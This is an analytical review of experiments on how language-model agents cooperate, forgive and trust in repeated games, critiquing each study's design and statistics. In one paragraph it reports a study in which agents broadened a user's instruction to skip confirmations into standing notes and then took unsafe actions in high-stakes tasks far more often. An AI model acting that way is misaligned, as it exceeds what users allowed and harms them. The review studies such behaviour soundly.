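A partner's opening defection may have nothing to do with its attitude to the other player. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had pairs of copies of the same model play ten-round games in five languages. Each player received a penalty of 2 for mutual cooperation and 6 for mutual defection, while a lone defector received 0 and its partner 10. They multiplied all four penalties, each time by one of ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000. This doesn't change which choices are best, so in theory it should not change behaviour.

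It did change, starting in round 1, before either agent had seen the other move. For each model, Han and colleagues subtracted the lowest cooperation rate across the ten factors from the highest:

| Model | Range in round 1 (percentage points) | Range in rounds 2–10 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 76.2 | 62.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 36.7 | 19.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 30.5 | 23.9 |
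| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 25.2 | 6.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 8.8 |
| Qwen3 235B | 5.0 | 10.5 |

With only 400 opening decisions per factor, chance alone could produce a range of up to about 8 points, which is enough to explain Qwen3's figure but none of the others.

The experiment can also help test whether the first round settles the rest of the game, though it was not designed for this. The size of the payoffs pushes agents towards a friendly or a hostile opening. If that opening settled later play, the range of cooperation across payoff sizes should be about as wide in later rounds as in the first. In Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite it is about a quarter as wide, and in Claude Haiku 4.5 about half, which is hard to reconcile with strong lock-in. In Grok 4.20 most of the difference persisted, but the payoffs stay in the prompt throughout, so they may have kept affecting its choices directly.

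Han and colleagues also found that, in all five models of their main analysis, a model's next move depended more on its own previous move than on its partner's. This suggests another way an early defection could have lasting effects. An agent might retaliate once and then keep defecting only because it repeats its own previous move.

But the same pattern can appear without inertia. Each agent's prompt told it that it was either cooperative or selfish, and Qwen3 cooperated about 7% of the time when told it was cooperative and 80% when told it was selfish, the reverse of what the words suggest. Because of this difference in prompts, an agent's last move can predict its next one without influencing it, as with pairs of people. An experimenter could test for inertia by giving otherwise identical agents records that differ only in the previous move.

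### Tolerance of occasional defection

Many models tolerate some defection. Chojnacki's *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems* (2025) reports that in *Nicer than Humans*, by Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 rarely defected unprovoked and favoured cooperation only when the opponent's defection rate was low. Their defection rate rose with the opponent's along an S-shaped curve.

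An agent that gives every past move the same weight can still react much more strongly to an early defection than to a late one. Suppose it cooperates as long as fewer than 30% of the partner's moves so far are defections. If the partner defects only in round 1, the defection rate is 100% after one round, 50% after two, 33% after three and 25% after four, so the agent defects in rounds 2, 3 and 4 and then cooperates again. If the partner's only defection comes in round 4 or later, the rate never rises above 25%, and the agent never retaliates.

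The gap becomes permanent if the partner reacts to the agent's moves. Suppose the partner defects once and otherwise copies the agent's previous move. If that defection comes in round 1, the agent's retaliation provokes new defections, the observed defection rate rises again, and both players end up defecting permanently. If it comes in round 4, cooperation continues. This agent has no primacy bias, since it would treat two finished records with the same number of defections identically. Early evidence influences it more only because it has little other evidence at that point, and mutual retaliation then locks in the effect.

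Chojnacki reports that the play of Mixtral 8x7B, a larger open model, did depend on how its opponent began. He simulated 250 games of up to 50 rounds against opponents that defected at random with a fixed probability. Mixtral usually defected in the first few rounds to get ahead. It tended to switch to cooperation if the opponent cooperated, but did not readily switch if the opponent's first moves were defections. Against opponents that defected less than 30% of the time, its games fell into two clusters, with Mixtral defecting in about 20% of rounds in one and 90% in the other.

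However, the games split in much the same way, into clusters at about 20% and 80%, when the opponent never defected. All these opponents opened identically, so their first moves can't explain the split. Chojnacki attributes it to the slight randomness in Mixtral's choices at a temperature of 0.1. The same randomness could have produced both clusters in the other games, for instance if an extra early defection by Mixtral made further defections more likely. A fairer test would compare games in which the opponent defected equally often but at different times.

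The data from Chojnacki's other experiment could be used for such a test on three small models, Gemma-2B, Gemma-2-2B and LLaMA3-8B. He gave them all 64 possible histories of three rounds and measured the probability of each move in round 4. In one history the model always cooperates and the partner defects only in round 1, and in another the partner defects only in round 2 instead. Comparing the two would isolate the effect of when the partner defects, though over a very short game. Chojnacki was studying how to steer the models' internal activity towards cooperation, and he plots the results by the number of defections on each side, so the plots don't show the order of the defections.

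### Apologies, compensation and repair

Akata and colleagues' program only resumed cooperating after its defection, but a partner can also make a conciliatory gesture. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, tested one in a Cournot game, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. With two firms, each firm's earnings were its own output multiplied by the difference between 15 and total output. In equilibrium, each produces 5 units and earns 25 points. If both cut production to 3.75 units, each earns about 28.

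Two agents based on Gemini Pro each began by producing 5 units and had cut their output to 3.75 by round 5. In round 6, the software overrode one agent and made it produce 5.625 units, the most profitable output against a firm that produces 3.75. The other agent retaliated by raising its output to 5. In round 7, the software cut the first agent's output to 2.5, well below the cooperative level, and the other agent returned to 3.75. It earned about 33 points, though it could have earned about 39 by exploiting the first agent's low output.

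Gemini Pro resumed cooperating within a round or two of a defection and lost some payoff by doing so. But Yao and colleagues illustrate this with a single run and don't say how often it happened. Their prompts may also have encouraged the behavior. In a related game, they instructed the agent in the cooperative prompt to match an opponent's low bids and to punish exploitation in the next round, which is close to telling it to play tit-for-tat.

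Yao and colleagues also wrote equations for how the agents' behaviour changes from round to round. When an agent can see the other's moves, the weight θ it gives to the other's payoff is

θ = (share of rounds remaining) × e^(−cE),

where E is how far the other's latest output exceeded the cooperative level and c is a constant. An earlier betrayal does not enter this formula at all. A second term, for punishment, does keep a memory of past betrayals, but one that shrinks every round and that a conciliatory move can erase. Neither term gives the first encounter special weight. Yao and colleagues derived the equations from the agents' written reasoning and their moves in these games, so they are a description of forgiving play and don't test whether first encounters matter.

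Words alone may do less to repair cooperation. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) showed pairs of copies of the same model a preset result for one round. Each agent decided whether to apologise, read the other's decision, and then chose its next move. The experiment produced 8,640 records from four models: Mistral Large 3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

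Apologies were a poor predictor of how an agent would then behave. Claude apologised even after mutual cooperation. Mistral apologised after its opponent had exploited it, then went on defecting even when the opponent cooperated. In a second experiment, an agent could add compensation to its apology by taking on some of the other agent's penalty. After one agent had defected on the other, apologies with compensation led to mutual cooperation between copies of GPT-5.5 and between copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not between copies of Claude or Mistral.

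The compensation was a smaller sacrifice than it sounds. The agents saw the adjusted penalties, but these didn't affect any later payoff, and each scenario ended after the next move. The agents also hadn't chosen the defection they were apologising for. The results therefore show how models respond to an isolated incident, but not whether an apology after a bad first round would change the other nine.

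Ufeoshi and colleagues came close to varying the order of events in one condition, where they gave some agents the result of the previous round as well as the current one, in every combination. Some agents therefore saw a betrayal followed by mutual cooperation, and others saw the reverse. But the betrayal was the most recent event in the second sequence, so ordinary retaliation would make that sequence look worse. Adding a third round of cooperation to the end of both histories would reduce this problem.

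### Moving the defection to a later round

GPT-4 never forgave a defection in round 1, while Gemini Pro forgave a betrayal in round 6 almost at once. This is roughly what a first-encounter effect would predict, but the difference could also be due to the model, game or prompt, which all varied between the experiments, or to the partner's behavior, since only Gemini Pro's partner made amends.

Chojnacki uses three-round histories that differ only in whether a single defection comes in round 1 or round 2, but he doesn't compare the two. None of the other studies varies only the timing of a single defection in a longer game. The studies show that some models are unforgiving, but to show primacy, an experiment would also have to find that the same models forgive a later defection more easily.

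Small changes to Akata and colleagues' game would be enough to test this. The partner could defect in round 1 for one group of agents and in round 6 for another, then cooperate for nine rounds in both. The prompt should not announce the last round. The later group would still see more cooperative moves, as in Lount and colleagues' experiments, so the experimenter should also compare written records of equal length. The agent with the 30% threshold would show a large difference in the live games and none in the written records, whereas an agent with a primacy bias would show a difference in both.

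### Defections that no agent chose

Some early defections in these data may be recording errors. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) re-examined the transcripts of their earlier study of 1,855 games. They had limited each reply to 1,024 tokens (pieces of text, usually a word or less). Some models used up the limit before answering, and the software silently replaced their empty replies with a fixed action. This happened in all four types of game, including a 15-round prisoner's dilemma, and invalidated the published results for one model, Kimi K2. In a word-matching game, 35.7% of the recorded moves were such substitutions. Among the valid replies in the prisoner's dilemma, average cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% in each block of rounds.

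When the software in Han and colleagues' experiment couldn't interpret a model's reply, it prompted the model again up to twice, then recorded a defection if it still couldn't interpret the reply. They checked that this happened in no more than 2% of decisions, and argue that it can only make the models look less cooperative than they are.

If 2% of replies are unreadable and recorded as defections, the resulting error can be larger than 2%. About 4% of games would begin with at least one false defection, and a third would contain one among their 20 moves. The false move appears in the other agent's next prompt, and that agent may defect in response. Among models that answer more than 95% of defections with a defection, as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro do, one unreadable reply in round 1 could start a long run of real retaliation. Discarding the false move afterwards would not remove its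 effects, so the experimenter would have to exclude or replay the whole game.

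## An unreliable teammate: failures in the first game against failures in the fourth

In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) varied when a partner failed in a series of games and measured how language-model agents treated that partner afterwards. The design resembles Lount and colleagues' experiments with people, except that the partner is a teammate who makes mistakes rather than an opponent who defects.

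### The escape-room game

Four agents, A to D, need a four-part password to escape from a room. Each part is the answer to an arithmetic puzzle, and each agent sees only its own puzzle. It also sees which agents have endorsed an answer to each of the other three, but not the answer itself. In each round, an agent can pass, volunteer a password, or pay one coin to see another agent's puzzle and solve it. A correct password frees every surviving agent, and an incorrect one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates a surviving agent at random. Each agent starts with four coins and scores the number it has left if it escapes, or zero if it doesn't.

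A, B and C are copies of the same model. D is a program whose script determines whether it answers the fourth puzzle correctly. The game doesn't reveal D's mistakes, so the other agents can discover a mistake only if one of them pays to solve D's puzzle and gets a different answer, or if a volunteer uses D's answer and dies. A conflicting answer points to D, but a death shows only that some part of the password was wrong.

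Each series with failures ran for 11 games, and the agents carried a running summary from one game to the next. Depending on the series, D failed only in game 1, games 1 and 2, games 1 to 3, games 4 and 5, or games 1 and 5. In a control condition, D was always right.

### What a paid check measures

Checking a teammate costs a coin, but skipping the check risks a fatal error, so an agent that stops checking is relying on that teammate. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) also defines trust as reduced monitoring. With this definition, an observer can measure trust without knowing an agent's internal state, and can separate it from cooperation, which can have other causes.

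A rough calculation shows when a check is worth its price. Suppose all four agents are alive, nobody else will volunteer, and an agent with four coins doubts only D's answer, which is wrong with probability q. Volunteering straight away earns an expected 4(1 − q) coins. Checking first leaves three coins but uses up a round, in which the agent has a one-in-four chance of elimination, so it earns an expected 2.25. Checking pays when

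2.25 > 4(1 − q), or q > 0.44.

With the uniform prior used earlier, the estimate of q after f failures in n games is (f + 1)/(n + 2). If D fails only in game 1, checking is worthwhile in games 2 and 3 but not from game 4 on. If D fails only in games 1 and 2, checking is worthwhile through game 5. Some extra checking after a bad start is sensible, but little of it should remain by the end of the series.

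Models also differ in how much they check strangers. To separate this habit from distrust, Chen ran each model without the summary, so that every game was its first, and used these games as a baseline. All the averages exclude games in which D was wrong.

The number of checks in the escape room measures how distrustfully an agent acts. The baseline removes the model's usual level of caution from that measure, but it can't show whether the remaining checks are sensible. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, calculated the cheapest course of action in 324 scenarios with imperfect partners. In 32 of them, testing a partner before starting work wasn't worth the fee, yet Claude Sonnet 5 bought a test in 29 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. The seven models bought 108 unnecessary tests in total, 61 of which could not have reduced later costs at all.

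### One failure in the first game

The table shows the total number of checks agents A, B and C made per game and the share aimed at D.

| Model | Checks: no history | Checks: reliable D | Checks: after D's failure in game 1 | Share at D: no history | Share at D: reliable D | Share at D: after D's failure in game 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 | 0.243 | 0.123 | 0.246 |
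| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 | 0.236 | 0.240 | 0.247 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 | 0.071 | 0.143 | 0.475 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 | 0.030 | 0.000 | 0.275 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 | 0.144 | 0.063 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 | 0.256 | 0.243 | 0.217 |

With a reliable partner, the four larger models checked about 60 to 85% less than they did without a history. GPT-5.4 Mini's checking fell by less, and Gemini Flash's hardly changed. Chen marks the GPT-5.4 Mini drop as statistically significant in one place and not in another.

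After a failure in game 1, Opus lost about a fifth of that reduction over the next ten games, and GPT-5.1 lost about a third. Gemini Pro lost all of it and kept checking as if it had no history with the team. Its average score fell from 3.79 coins to 2.53. A zero in game 1 alone would have lowered the average only to about 3.4, so most of the drop must have come from games in which D was right.

Chen describes a general rise in checking after the first-game failure, but Sonnet made 2.19 checks per game, compared with 2.20 when D was always reliable, and Gemini Flash made fewer than before. Sonnet's checking could still have risen slightly, because the average for a reliable partner includes game 1, which the agents played without any history, and the average after a failure excludes it. If the series with a reliable partner also lasted 11 games and Sonnet made its usual 5.30 checks in the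 first, it would have averaged about 1.9 in the others. The rise would then be roughly 0.3 checks per game, shared among three agents.

Chen also distinguishes GPT-5.1 and Gemini Pro, which single out the culprit, from Opus and Sonnet, which recheck the whole team. Whether Opus fits that description depends on the baseline. After the failure, it aimed the same share of its checks at D as it did without a history, but twice the share it did when D was reliable. Multiplying each share by the total number of checks suggests that Opus checked D about 0.16 times per game when D was reliable and 0.52 times after the failure. Nearly half of its extra checks went to D, compared with just over a third of Gemini Pro's.

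### Failures in games 1 and 2 or in games 4 and 5

By the end of game 8, D has failed twice and been right six times in both of these schedules. Only the order differs, whereas the evidence in Lount and colleagues' groups was not fully matched. Chen compares the share of checks aimed at D in games 9 to 11:

| Model | Failures in games 1 and 2 | Failures in games 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
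| GPT-5.1 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.21 | 0.43 |

Sonnet leaned weakly in the same direction as Opus.

An agent that only counted failures would give D a 0.70 chance of being right in game 9 under either schedule. With a discount factor of 0.9, which gives older games less weight, the estimate is 0.78 after the early failures and 0.72 after the later ones. Giving slightly more weight to recent games therefore predicts what GPT-5.1 and Gemini Pro did. Chen suggests that these two models hold a failure against a partner for longer when it breaks a good record. That may be so, but the later schedule also left D only three correct games after its last failure, instead of six.

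Experiments that ask people how much they trust an AI system have the same difficulty. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 364 people 14 images with an AI system's labels, and in most conditions one label was wrong. Trust afterwards averaged 3.11 out of 5 when the first image was mislabeled and 3.01 when the last one was. Freel and colleagues attribute the lower score partly to the fact that people who saw the error last saw no correct labels afterwards that could restore their trust.

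Opus aimed more of its checks at D when D failed in the first game than when it failed in the fourth, even though D had twice as many correct games in which to recover from the early failures. Chen calls this a first-impression effect and suggests that, when the failures came in the fourth game, the three good games before them partly protected D from later suspicion.

It could also come from how the agents discovered the failures. Without a history, Opus checked D's puzzle about 1.2 times per game, so in game 1 it had a good chance of finding a conflicting answer, which identified D as the source. If three good games had lowered that rate to about 0.16, the level for a reliable partner, the agents were more likely to discover a mistake in game 4 when a volunteer died. The survivors then knew that an answer was wrong but not who had given it.

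Perret and colleagues describe a similar buffer in a model with no bias towards early evidence. Their trusting strategy monitors every move until the partner has built up a good enough record, then monitors each later move with probability p. If one of these later checks catches a defection, the strategy plays tit-for-tat for the rest of the game. With p = 0.25, two accidental defections in a row would both go unnoticed 56% of the time, but in the opening rounds they would always count against the partner.

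Agents can often tell who is reliable when they have a usable history. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) reports that frontier models picked out the most reliable of four peers more than 85% of the time, even on a hard set of questions. In the escape room, agents first have to work out who was wrong. Announcing every wrong answer at the end of each game would give both groups the same information. If Opus still checked D more after early failures, primacy would be a much better explanation.

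The total number of checks doesn't show whether the timing of D's failures mattered. Over the whole series, Opus made 2.51 checks per game when D failed in games 4 and 5, and 2.23 when D failed in games 1 and 2. But only the higher figure includes game 1, because D was wrong in that game under the other schedule. If Opus made its usual 4.86 checks in game 1, it averaged about 2.2 in the other eight games, which is almost the same as the lower figure.

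### Failures in a row or four games apart

Chen also reports the share of checks that the two Claude models aimed at D over the whole series:

| D's failures | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | 0.246 | 0.247 |
| Games 1 and 2 | 0.527 | 0.573 |
| Games 1, 2 and 3 | 0.594 | 0.448 |
| Games 4 and 5 | 0.274 | 0.388 |
| Games 1 and 5 | 0.368 | 0.237 |

Both models checked D much more often after it failed in games 1 and 2 than after it failed in games 1 and 5, even though its last failure was more recent in the scattered schedule. The total number of checks was almost the same (2.23 and 2.27 for Opus, 2.13 and 2.11 for Sonnet), so clustering the failures changed which teammates the agents checked.

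Part of the gap for Opus arises because the average for the scattered schedule covers nine games, three of which come before the second failure. If Opus behaved in those three games as it did after a single failure, its share in the last six was about 0.43, closer to the 0.53 for adjacent failures. The same correction leaves Sonnet at about 0.23, so its gap is as large as before.

Chen concludes that clustered failures do more lasting damage wherever they occur. Sonnet's results fit this, with a share of 0.388 after failures in games 4 and 5 and 0.237 after scattered ones. Opus's results show the opposite, with shares of 0.274 and 0.368. The figure for games 4 and 5 is artificially low because it includes three games played before any failure, but Opus's results don't clearly show that adjacent failures matter more once D has a good record.

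A possible reason is how bad D's record looked at its worst. After failures in games 1 and 2, the estimated chance that D will be right next time is only 0.25. After game 5, it is 0.57 both in the scattered schedule and when D failed in games 4 and 5. All three estimates return to 0.70 by the end of game 8 if the agent still has the whole record. An agent that wrote "D is unreliable" in its summary after game 2 might not revise its opinion as fully.

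Chen likewise suggests that two failures in a row make a firmer story than two scattered ones, and that the running summary carries this story forward. *Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) explains that an agent working from a summary can act only on what the summary kept, and that different histories can produce the same summary. A note that D "made mistakes early on" would fit two failures in three games as well as two in ten. *Belief Memory* (2026) gives a similar example, in which an agent stores the conclusion that a web service failed and loses the possibility that the fault was temporary. It proposes storing several explanations with probabilities, so that the agent tries the service again and updates the probabilities.

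Other experiments suggest that repeated rewriting makes this worse. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models write lessons from the same set of completed household tasks, either all at once or in batches. Agents using the lessons written batch by batch succeeded 17 to 38 percentage points less often. Zhang and colleagues think early generalisations anchor later rewrites, so small errors build up.

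Notes can also turn one event into a standing rule. In Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues' *The Memory Trap* (2026), users told agents to stop asking for confirmation during small coding chores. The agents wrote 599 notes about this, and 93% were broader than the user's instruction. In later high-stakes tasks involving a single item, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 took unsafe actions 4 to 20 times as often with these notes as with raw transcripts of the same conversations. A note about an unreliable teammate could likewise become an instruction to always check D.

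None of this shows that the summaries caused the pattern in the escape room, because every agent with a memory had a summary. Repeating the two-failure schedules with a plain list of past games instead of the summary would test this. If adjacent failures then did no more damage than scattered ones, the summary would be the likely cause.

Scattered failures did more harm in an experiment with people. In *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid* (2006), Sanchez had 120 people drive a simulated farm vehicle for an hour with a collision warning system that made 11 errors. They could check on the system by looking outside, but this interrupted their steering. People checked more when the errors were spread over the hour than when they all came in the first half, but trusted the system least when the errors came in the second half. The checking result contradicts Chen's less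 directly than it seems to, because checks were averaged over the whole hour, including 30 error-free minutes for drivers whose errors came early, and because errors within the same half hour aren't necessarily adjacent.

### Few runs, and mistakes instead of betrayals

Chen ran each model ten times on each failure schedule and five times with a reliable partner. The four bigger models checked noticeably less with a reliable partner, but the late-game comparison between early and later failures has no confidence intervals and covers only three games in each of ten runs. GPT-5.1 averaged 1.87 checks per game across the failure schedules, or about 56 checks over 30 games, so the difference between 0.82 and 0.92 amounts to five or six checks. The gaps for Opus and Gemini Pro are wider, but they also come from only ten runs per schedule.

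D's failures also differ from defections because D gains nothing from a wrong answer. The agents therefore have reason to doubt its competence but not its intentions.

D is also a fixed script that never reacts to being checked, so it and an agent cannot get stuck retaliating against each other. An agent that keeps checking D after the failures have stopped finds a correct answer every time. Any suspicion left in games 9 to 11 has therefore persisted despite repeated evidence in D's favour, some of it from checks the agents paid for.

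## Long memories and retaliation: 500-round games between language models

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu and colleagues had copies of the same language model play each other, so the players could retaliate, unlike Chen's scripted teammate. They also varied the history length from 0 to 80 rounds.

### Seven models in four games

The seven models were open, had 7 to 120 billion parameters, and were well behind the strongest models of late 2026. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gave each agent 200 points and mutual defection gave each 100. If only one defected, it got 300 and its partner got nothing. In the public goods game, three agents each chose whether to keep a point or put it in a pool, which was multiplied by 1.5 and split equally among them. In the traveler's dilemma, two agents each claimed 2, 3, 4 or 5 points. Both received the lower claim, and if the claims differed, the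 agent with the lower claim also took 2 points from the other. In the trust game, one player always gained by defecting, while the other did best by matching the first player's move.

Liu and colleagues told the agents in the prompt that the chance of another round was 99%. With these prisoner's dilemma payoffs, cooperating against grim trigger becomes worthwhile at 50%. If games had really had a 1% chance of ending after each round, half would have ended by round 69. But Liu and colleagues describe each run as 500 rounds long, so the stated chance apparently didn't determine when games ended. They ran every combination of model, game and history length three times.

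Cooperation fell as the history grew longer in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the other 10, it mostly stayed above 95% at history lengths of 2 or more. The table shows the percentage of cooperative moves in six of the 28 combinations.

| Model and game | 0 rounds visible | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47.4 | 99.1 | 92.1 | 36.2 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
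| Gemma-3-12B, prisoner's dilemma | 2.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-4-Scout, public goods | 3.8 | 90.0 | 82.6 | 71.3 | 64.5 | 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, traveler's dilemma | 25.9 | 98.3 | 88.9 | 50.2 | 61.9 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, trust game | 0.2 | 100 | 50.8 | 47.0 | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 3.4 | 82.8 | 92.7 | 98.7 | 14.8 | 7.3 |

In 15 of the 18 declining combinations, cooperation was more than 20 percentage points lower at length 80 than at length 2. The other three all involve Mistral-7B, whose cooperation rate in the trust game fell only from 37.8% to 34.8%.

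The Qwen agents came closer to cooperating than their row suggests. Liu and colleagues count only a claim of 5 as cooperation in the traveler's dilemma, but at length 80 the Qwen agents still earned 3.97 points a round, so they must have claimed 4 nearly every time. That is much closer to full cooperation than to mutual defection, which earns each agent 2 points.

### How one defection fills the record

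In Liu and colleagues' explanation, one agent eventually defects by chance, because the agents choose their moves with some randomness. The other sees this in its record and defects in return. Both moves then stay in both prompts for as many rounds as the history length allows. If the first agent retaliates in turn, the record soon holds several defections, and the more it holds, the less likely either agent is to cooperate. Two or three rounds of cooperation are enough to clear the defections from a short history, but a long history keeps them in the prompts for dozens of rounds, during which the agents add more.

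A simple calculation shows how sharply recovery can depend on history length. Suppose two agents always cooperate when they see no defection, but both cooperate in only half of the rounds while any defection is visible. To clear a record of H rounds, they need H mutually cooperative rounds in a row, which takes an average of

2^(H+1) − 2 rounds.

That is 6 rounds at length 2, 14 at length 3, 62 at length 5 and 2,046 at length 10. These imaginary agents have no primacy bias. Real agents don't need an unbroken record of cooperation before they cooperate, but GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell most steeply in the same range, from 84.9% at length 3 to 36.2% at length 5.

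The written reasoning that Liu and colleagues reproduce fits their account. In round 3 of a trust game, a Gemma agent that could see two past rounds switched to cooperation after a defection to see whether its partner would follow. In round 256 of another game, a Gemma agent that could see 80 past rounds kept defecting because its partner's behaviour was "unwavering", although the partner was a copy of the same model and may only have been responding to the agent's own behaviour. In the public goods game, a GPT-OSS-20B agent that could see 20 past rounds decided to contribute only after both other players had contributed together, but if all three agents follow that rule, none of them can contribute first.

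Longer histories also made the three runs of some combinations vary much more. For Llama-4-Scout in the public goods game, the standard deviation between runs rose from 0.2 percentage points at length 2 to 24 at length 80. The clearest case is GPT-OSS-120B in the traveler's dilemma at length 40, with an average of 34.2% and a standard deviation of 46.6, which is possible only if one run cooperated almost throughout and the other two hardly at all. The model, prompt and rules were the same each time, so chance events during the game must have determined whether a pair cooperated.

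Liu and colleagues attribute the differences between runs to random events early in the game. That is plausible, but they don't compare the first rounds of runs that went well with those of runs that went badly. A pair could instead have cooperated for 150 rounds before the first damaging defection.

### Replacing old rounds with good ones

In their experiment with invented histories, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds of the trust game in the prompt but replaced the oldest ones with mutual cooperation. They updated the history every round, so a real defection disappeared once it was old enough to be replaced. The next table compares these agents with agents that saw the same number of real rounds and no invented ones.

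| Model | 2 real rounds | 78 invented, then 2 real | 40 real rounds | 40 invented, then 40 real | 80 real rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.8% | 97.4% | 8.3% | 31.6% | 6.9% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 45.0% | 87.9% | 3.6% | 11.6% | 2.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 51.2% | 84.0% | 11.8% | 10.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.7% | 36.3% | 3.7% | 13.5% | 3.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8% | 45.4% | 38.3% | 28.5% | 34.8% |

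All five models cooperated more with 78 invented rounds and two real ones than with two real rounds alone, so a long record of good behaviour increases cooperation. Agents seem more willing to overlook a defection after a long history of cooperation, much like the students in Lount and colleagues' study after ten cooperative rounds.

Of these experiments, the ones with 40 invented rounds come closest to testing primacy, and they give it little support. Every record began with 40 rounds of perfect cooperation. Even if only 11% of the moves in the real rounds were cooperative, more than half of all the moves the models could see were cooperative, yet Gemma and Llama-4-Scout cooperated in only about 11% of rounds. If these models gave extra weight to the earliest evidence, the invented rounds should have led them to cooperate more. They seem to have given more weight to recent moves, or to defections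 wherever they occurred.

Llama-3.3-70B may be an exception, but its average of 31.6% has a standard deviation of 35 points. Liu and colleagues also didn't test the reverse order, a bad opening followed by invented cooperation, so the experiment can't distinguish a preference for recent evidence from a strong reaction to defection.

In the traveler's dilemma, they also tested a mixed history. They took the invented rounds from moves that agents had really made and changed each to the highest or lowest claim, so that the history contained both cooperation and blatant defection. When the history ended with two real rounds, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 41.8% of the time after a purely cooperative history and 3.1% after the mixed one. Mistral-7B fell from 52.4% to 28.8%, while both Llama models stayed at about 100%.

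### Agents with different memories

If a long record makes an agent retaliate more, an agent that sees 80 rounds of history should cooperate less than an opponent that sees only two. In the trust game, this happened in all five models that Liu and colleagues tested, by 10 to 28 percentage points. For Llama-4-Scout, the agent with the longer history cooperated 4.2% of the time and the other 32.3%. Both agents had played the same game, so a worse past can't explain the difference.

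However, the agent with the short history was always Player 1, and the payoffs of this game differ between the two roles, which could account for part of the gap. In the public goods game, which treats all players alike, the results were less uniform. When one short-memory agent played with two long-memory agents, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 37.7% of the time with the short history and 5.0% with the long one, while Mistral-7B cooperated 70.6% and 48.8% of the time, respectively. The gap was only about 5 points for Gemma and almost zero for the two Llama models.

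Liu and colleagues describe the effect on the rest of the group as a contagion of distrust. GPT-OSS-20B fits that description: cooperation in its groups fell from 47.4% to 28.2% when one of three short-memory agents received a long history. But groups of Llama-4-Scout agents cooperated slightly more after the same change, and still more with two long-memory members. Their cooperation fell to 45.8% when all three had long histories.

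### Written reasoning and retraining

Each agent normally wrote out its reasoning before choosing a move. When Liu and colleagues repeated the games with a prompt that asked for the move alone, the decline in cooperation disappeared in some games. Llama-3.3-70B, which cooperated only 6.9% of the time in the trust game at length 80, cooperated every time without written reasoning. Liu and colleagues suggest that writing out a long list of past defections makes it easier for an agent to justify another one.

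The researchers chose the trust game for this comparison because that was where reasoning hurt Llama-3.3-70B's results the most. In four of the 28 combinations, cooperation at length 80 was higher with reasoning than without. Gemma contributed to the public goods pool 53% of the time with reasoning and never without it. GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 96.8% at length 2 to 25.3% at length 80 even without written reasoning. However, OpenAI built the GPT-OSS models to reason before they answer, so the model may have reasoned even when asked to be brief.

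Many of the rates without reasoning are exactly 0% or 100% at almost every length. An agent that always gives the same answer may not be using the record, so its cooperation doesn't show that it is forgiving its partner. The results at length 3 are also suspicious. Without reasoning, Gemma contributed 79% of the time at that length and never at any other, and several models' rates at length 3 are close to their rates with reasoning. Some of those runs may have used the wrong prompt.

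In their last test, Liu and colleagues retrained Mistral-7B by adding a small set of new weights. They trained it on 1,751 pieces of reasoning from the public goods game, selected for their focus on future rounds and long-term benefits. At length 80, the model's cooperation rose from 50.3% to 99.9% in that game, from 85.3% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma, from 34.8% to 100% in the trust game and from 16.6% to 95.9% in the traveler's dilemma.

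Liu and colleagues see this as evidence that thinking about the future protects cooperation. They selected the examples by style, without looking at the final move, but 98% of the reasoning in this style ended in cooperation. The model may therefore have learned to cooperate whatever happens. A game against a partner that always defects would help settle the question, since an agent that understands long-term incentives should stop cooperating with it.

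### What is left of round 1

With 80 visible rounds, the opening move drops out of the prompt after round 81, and the agents play the remaining 419 rounds without it. With 5 visible rounds, where GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation had already fallen to 36.2%, the opening move drops out after round 6. A bad opening can still matter late in these games only because the agents retaliated against it, and then against each other's retaliation, so the rounds they can still see keep them defecting.

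This kind of lock-in can occur even with a short record. With one visible round, Gemma contributed in 0% of rounds in the public goods game and cooperated in 100% of rounds in the prisoner's dilemma. In both games, each round repeated the one before it. With two visible rounds, its contribution rate in the public goods game rose to 74%. A second visible round may have been enough to show an agent that moves could change.

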